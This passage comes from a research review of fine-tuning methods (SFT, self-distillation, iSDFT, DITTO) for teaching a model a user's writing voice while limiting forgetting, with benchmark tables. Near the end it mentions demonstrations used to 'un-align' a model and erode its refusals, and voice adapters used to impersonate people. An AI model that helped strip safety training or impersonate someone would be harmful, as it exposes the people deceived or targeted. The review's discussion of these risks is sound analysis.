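Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B Instruct separately on chemistry questions, calls to software tools and medical questions. They then tested its older abilities on six benchmarks, including HumanEval. Before training, the model averaged 65.5% on those six and scored 65.8% on HumanEval:

| Measure | Chemistry | Tool use | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
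| New task, before training | 32.1% | 42.9% | 30.1% |
| New task, SFT | 66.2% | 63.2% | 35.5% |
| New task, SDFT | 70.2% | 70.6% | 40.2% |
| Older abilities, SFT | 53.4% | 56.0% | 60.2% |
| Older abilities, SDFT | 64.5% | 65.4% | 65.4% |
| HumanEval, SFT | 54.8% | 50.0% | 62.1% |
| HumanEval, SDFT | 68.9% | 68.3% | 67.7% |

SDFT learned more than SFT on every task, and its average score on older tasks fell by at most one point. The biggest difference was on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions such as those about length and format. The IFEval score fell from 74.3% to 35.3% after SFT on chemistry, but only to 66.8% after SDFT. A writing assistant needs this ability while the user's adapter is active, so switching the adapter off would not solve the problem.

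The researchers also tried repairing the damage after SFT by training the model further to match the original on general prompts. The older average recovered to between 60.2% and 63.7%, still below SDFT.

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the result to how little the model has to change. On tool use, the SFT model's KL divergence from the original model was 1.26 nats. The teacher's was 0.68, although the teacher solved every problem when shown the matching demonstration. A good teacher isn't enough, though, because training the student on responses the teacher had written worked less well than correcting the student's own.

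SDFT needs a model that learns well from examples in its prompt. On chemistry, a 3-billion-parameter model did worse with SDFT than with SFT, while a 7-billion-parameter model did four points better and a 14-billion-parameter model seven points better. SDFT also takes about four times as long as SFT. The tasks all had correct answers and the medical training set had about 20,000 questions, so the results are weak evidence of how well SDFT would learn a style from seven emails.

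### Limiting the teacher's influence

SDFT always pulls the student toward the teacher's full probabilities. Khamis, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *iSDFT*, published in September, replace this target with a compromise. If P is the student's distribution over the next token and T is the teacher's, the new target Q solves:

$$\min_Q\; \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P)\quad\text{such that}\quad \mathbb{E}_{v \sim Q}\left[\log \frac{T(v)}{P(v)}\right] \ge \rho\,\mathrm{KL}(T \,\|\, P)$$

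In words, Q stays as close to the student as it can while carrying at least a set share, ρ, of the information that the demonstration gave the teacher. The solution is a blend of the two distributions:

$$Q(v) \;\propto\; P(v)^{1-\lambda}\,T(v)^{\lambda}$$

The software searches for the λ that meets the requirement at each token. For the greetings above, the targets are:

| ρ | Target for the blunt greeting |
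|---|---|
| 0.25 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 31% |
| 0.75 | 36% |
| 1 | 40% |

A ρ of 0.25 is a mild limit, since it still takes the blunt greeting more than halfway from 10% to 40%, rather than a quarter of the way. The limit is also temporary, because Khamis and colleagues raise ρ from 0.25 to 1 over the first 150 training steps, after which the target is the full teacher again. They also add a small permanent penalty for differing from a frozen copy of the original model.

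Across four models and two tasks, iSDFT beat SDFT on the new task in seven of eight cases and tied in the other, with an average gain of 2.7 points. In 48 comparisons of older abilities before and after training, 73% of scores fell by no more than half a point with iSDFT, against 52% with the best competing method. The typical difference from SDFT was small, with a median change of −0.05 points for iSDFT and −0.25 for SDFT.

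In tests on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the gradual target improved the new skill, while the penalty improved retention in 26 of 32 comparisons and worsened it in five. When the same model learned tool use and then chemistry, it lost 2.0 points on tool use with iSDFT and 2.1 with SDFT. Most of the protection against forgetting seems to come from the penalty, a much older idea than the information budget. DITTO's fixed reference model plays a loosely similar role.

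### Two ways to use a demonstration

DITTO and SDFT both train on the model's own samples, and neither requires judgments from the user. DITTO contrasts each sample with the user's text, so training acts directly on the user's words, whereas SDFT puts that text only in the teacher's prompt, so the student learns the model's interpretation of it.

This gives SDFT an advantage when a draft is already good. DITTO still treats that draft as the loser, while an SDFT teacher would leave it almost unchanged. SDFT should also be less prone to memorizing the demonstration, because the user's text is never the training target.

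Self-distillation is probably weaker at teaching unusual phrases, because the teacher can correct only the positions that the student reaches. If a demonstration has the subject line "WTF even happens in Tenet?", the teacher may favor "WTF" as the first word, but training can't reinforce "even" as the second word until the student has started writing "WTF".

Hao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation*, found the same pattern in tasks that don't involve style. On mathematics problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts, distillation on the student's own attempts barely helped, although a teacher with extra information did much better than the student. Training on the teacher's attempts improved the student substantially. In a test with invented facts, longer answers took longer to learn, which would be expected if the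 student can learn each part only after the part before it.

Hao and colleagues' remedy is to find the passage that needs revision, have the teacher rewrite only that passage, and train the student on the rewrite. In an email, the teacher might replace a bland subject line and leave the rest to the student. The method did well on mathematics, code and multi-step tasks, but they didn't try it on style.

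SDFT has another flaw that matters more for voice than for chemistry. The student sometimes picks up phrases that make sense only for the teacher, such as "Following the example..." Shenfeld and colleagues suppress these by ignoring the loss on the first few tokens of each response. In an email, this means the student isn't trained on the greeting.

They also report that SDFT works poorly when a task requires a fundamental change in how the model writes. For example, it was hard to teach a model to write out its reasoning if it didn't already do so. It isn't clear whether a new voice counts as such a change. But SDFT forgets less because it stays close to the original model, which is where the default voice comes from, so better retention could mean a weaker personal voice.

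### Whether a poor imitator can teach a voice

The SDFT teacher is a prompted model, and prompted models imitate private individuals poorly. In Sawant's blog study, putting five samples in the prompt barely brought the model's posts closer to the blogger's, as measured by LUAR. If the student only learns to match such a teacher, training would save the user from including samples in every prompt but would not improve the voice.

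There are two reasons to expect more from SDFT. Its teacher is given what the person wrote for the same request, whereas Sawant's model was given only their other posts. The teacher also changes during training. In the greeting example, the demonstration multiplies the odds of a blunt greeting by six, from 1:9 to 6:9. With a frozen teacher, the student's rate of blunt greetings would rise to 40% and stop there. If the teacher is repeatedly updated to match the student, and the demonstration multiplies the odds by six each time, the rate rises to 80% and then 96%.

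The effect would probably shrink as the student improved, but the same feedback could also exaggerate a habit to the point of caricature. Shenfeld and colleagues found that a frozen teacher gave weaker results and that using the current student as the teacher made training unstable, so their teacher follows the student slowly.

For broad traits, a student can do as well as a prompted model. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026), the teacher is given the user's next message, such as a request for a more formal version. A simulated user wanted concise, casual summaries for beginners. The trained model beat the original in over 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions and in over 95% after 200. It matched or exceeded a model prompted with a description of these preferences. But many people share these preferences, and the same language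 model simulated the user and judged the results.

The closest test on people's own writing is Lai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MIRROR*. They trained a single model for all users to write paper abstracts, news headlines and paper topics. The student saw a request and some of the user's earlier texts, while the teacher also saw what the user had really written. A language model then scored how well the style of each output matched the user's text, with higher scores being better:

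| Model and task | Untuned, no user texts | SFT | Self-distillation | Self-distillation plus content words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, abstracts | 8.36 | 7.99 | 8.33 | 8.39 |
| 1.7B, headlines | 4.52 | 4.73 | 4.69 | 4.89 |
| 1.7B, paper topics | 8.00 | 8.36 | 8.29 | 8.44 |
| 4B, abstracts | 8.50 | 8.08 | 8.46 | 8.52 |
| 4B, headlines | 5.41 | 4.97 | 5.10 | 5.27 |
| 4B, paper topics | 8.44 | 8.31 | 8.34 | 8.35 |

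For the last column, the researchers added SFT on informative words, such as technical terms and names, that already appeared in the student's prompt.

In four of six cases, self-distillation alone scored below the untuned model, which knew nothing about the user. Either the training taught little style or the judge could barely detect it. Headlines and abstracts also leave little room for a personal voice. Lai and colleagues did find less forgetting with self-distillation than with SFT when they tested the models on writing product and music reviews.

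Related work has other aims. *OSPD* (2026) uses self-distillation to keep role-playing characters consistent, with a full character profile in the teacher's prompt. *Rubric-Aware On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Personalization* (2026) concerns what a user needs to know rather than how they write. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) transfer the effect of a fixed prompt into a model's weights while preserving other abilities better than the methods they compared it with. They worked with instructions and problem-solving experience, but a prompt full of someone's emails would be an obvious candidate too.

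Self-distillation is a well-supported remedy for forgetting, but it has not yet been tested as a way to teach a voice. No published study appears to have used it to train a model on one real person's texts and measured the result with an authorship embedding or with readers who know that person.

### What should stay fixed

A user who wants a model to use their punctuation presumably doesn't want it to get worse at following instructions or telling the truth, but narrow training can accidentally cause both. After SFT on chemistry, the score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell from 47.9% to 36.8%. With SDFT, it fell only to 46.5%.

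People can also use demonstrations to change a model's behavior deliberately. DITTO's ranking doesn't distinguish phrasing from behavior. Shaikh and colleagues warn that it could be especially useful for "un-alignment", undoing the training that keeps a model from acting harmfully, though they didn't test this. They note that the current arrangement is also problematic, because a few large companies decide how models behave and disclose little about it.

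In principle, self-distillation should resist such misuse better, because the training signal depends on how the model itself responds to the example. If the model still declines after seeing a bad demonstration, the teacher pulls the student toward declining. But the teacher's weights follow the student's, so this resistance could weaken over time. None of the six benchmarks for older abilities measures this resistance.

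Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their method, which can't distinguish a harmless preference from an attempt to steer the model toward unsafe behavior. They suggest adding principles to the teacher's prompt for interpreting what the user says. The student would then learn the user's preferences as interpreted through those principles, but they haven't tested this either.

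In *Personalisation within Bounds*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) proposed a three-tier policy framework for deciding who sets such limits. National and international rules set the outer limits, the organization that provides the model adds its own, and users can personalize the model within both. The argument for letting users personalize at all is based on the problem with pooled preferences.

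Most features of a voice, such as greetings and semicolons, fit within these bounds because no law or company policy needs to regulate them. The difficult cases are habits that are both style and conduct, such as routinely exaggerating, insulting people or stating guesses as facts. A faithful model would repeat these habits in far more messages than the person could write. A provider could reasonably copy the person's bluntness and leave out the false claims, but a method that learns from whole texts doesn't separate them.

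The framework also depends on a provider that can enforce it. Anyone who trains an open model on their own computer is bound by the law but not by a provider's safeguards. Limits on hosted services are still worthwhile because most people use those services, but they can't be the only protection.

### Impersonation

A personal model could also help someone impersonate the person it imitates. Anyone who has that person's texts could train one without their permission, and a colleague or former partner may have hundreds of their emails.

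Prompted imitations often fail authorship tests, but deceiving a reader can be easier than passing such a test. In the small *Panza* test, people who knew the users found the trained models' emails only slightly more suspicious than real ones, even though they were looking for signs of a bot. An ordinary recipient isn't looking for those signs, and a three-line request gives them little evidence to judge by.

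Better personalization makes this problem worse, because the user and the impostor both want a model that writes like the user. A service could reduce the risk by training only on text, such as sent mail, from an account the user has proved is theirs. It could also treat the adapter as sensitive data, since anyone who copies it can write in that person's voice. Neither measure would stop someone who trains a model privately, so recipients need to confirm unusual requests another way instead of treating a familiar style as proof of identity.

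Ownership is less clear when the person has agreed to the training. An employer might train an adapter on an employee's work emails and keep using it after the employee leaves. Rules about what users may do with their own models don't settle this case, because the person whose voice it imitates is no longer the user.
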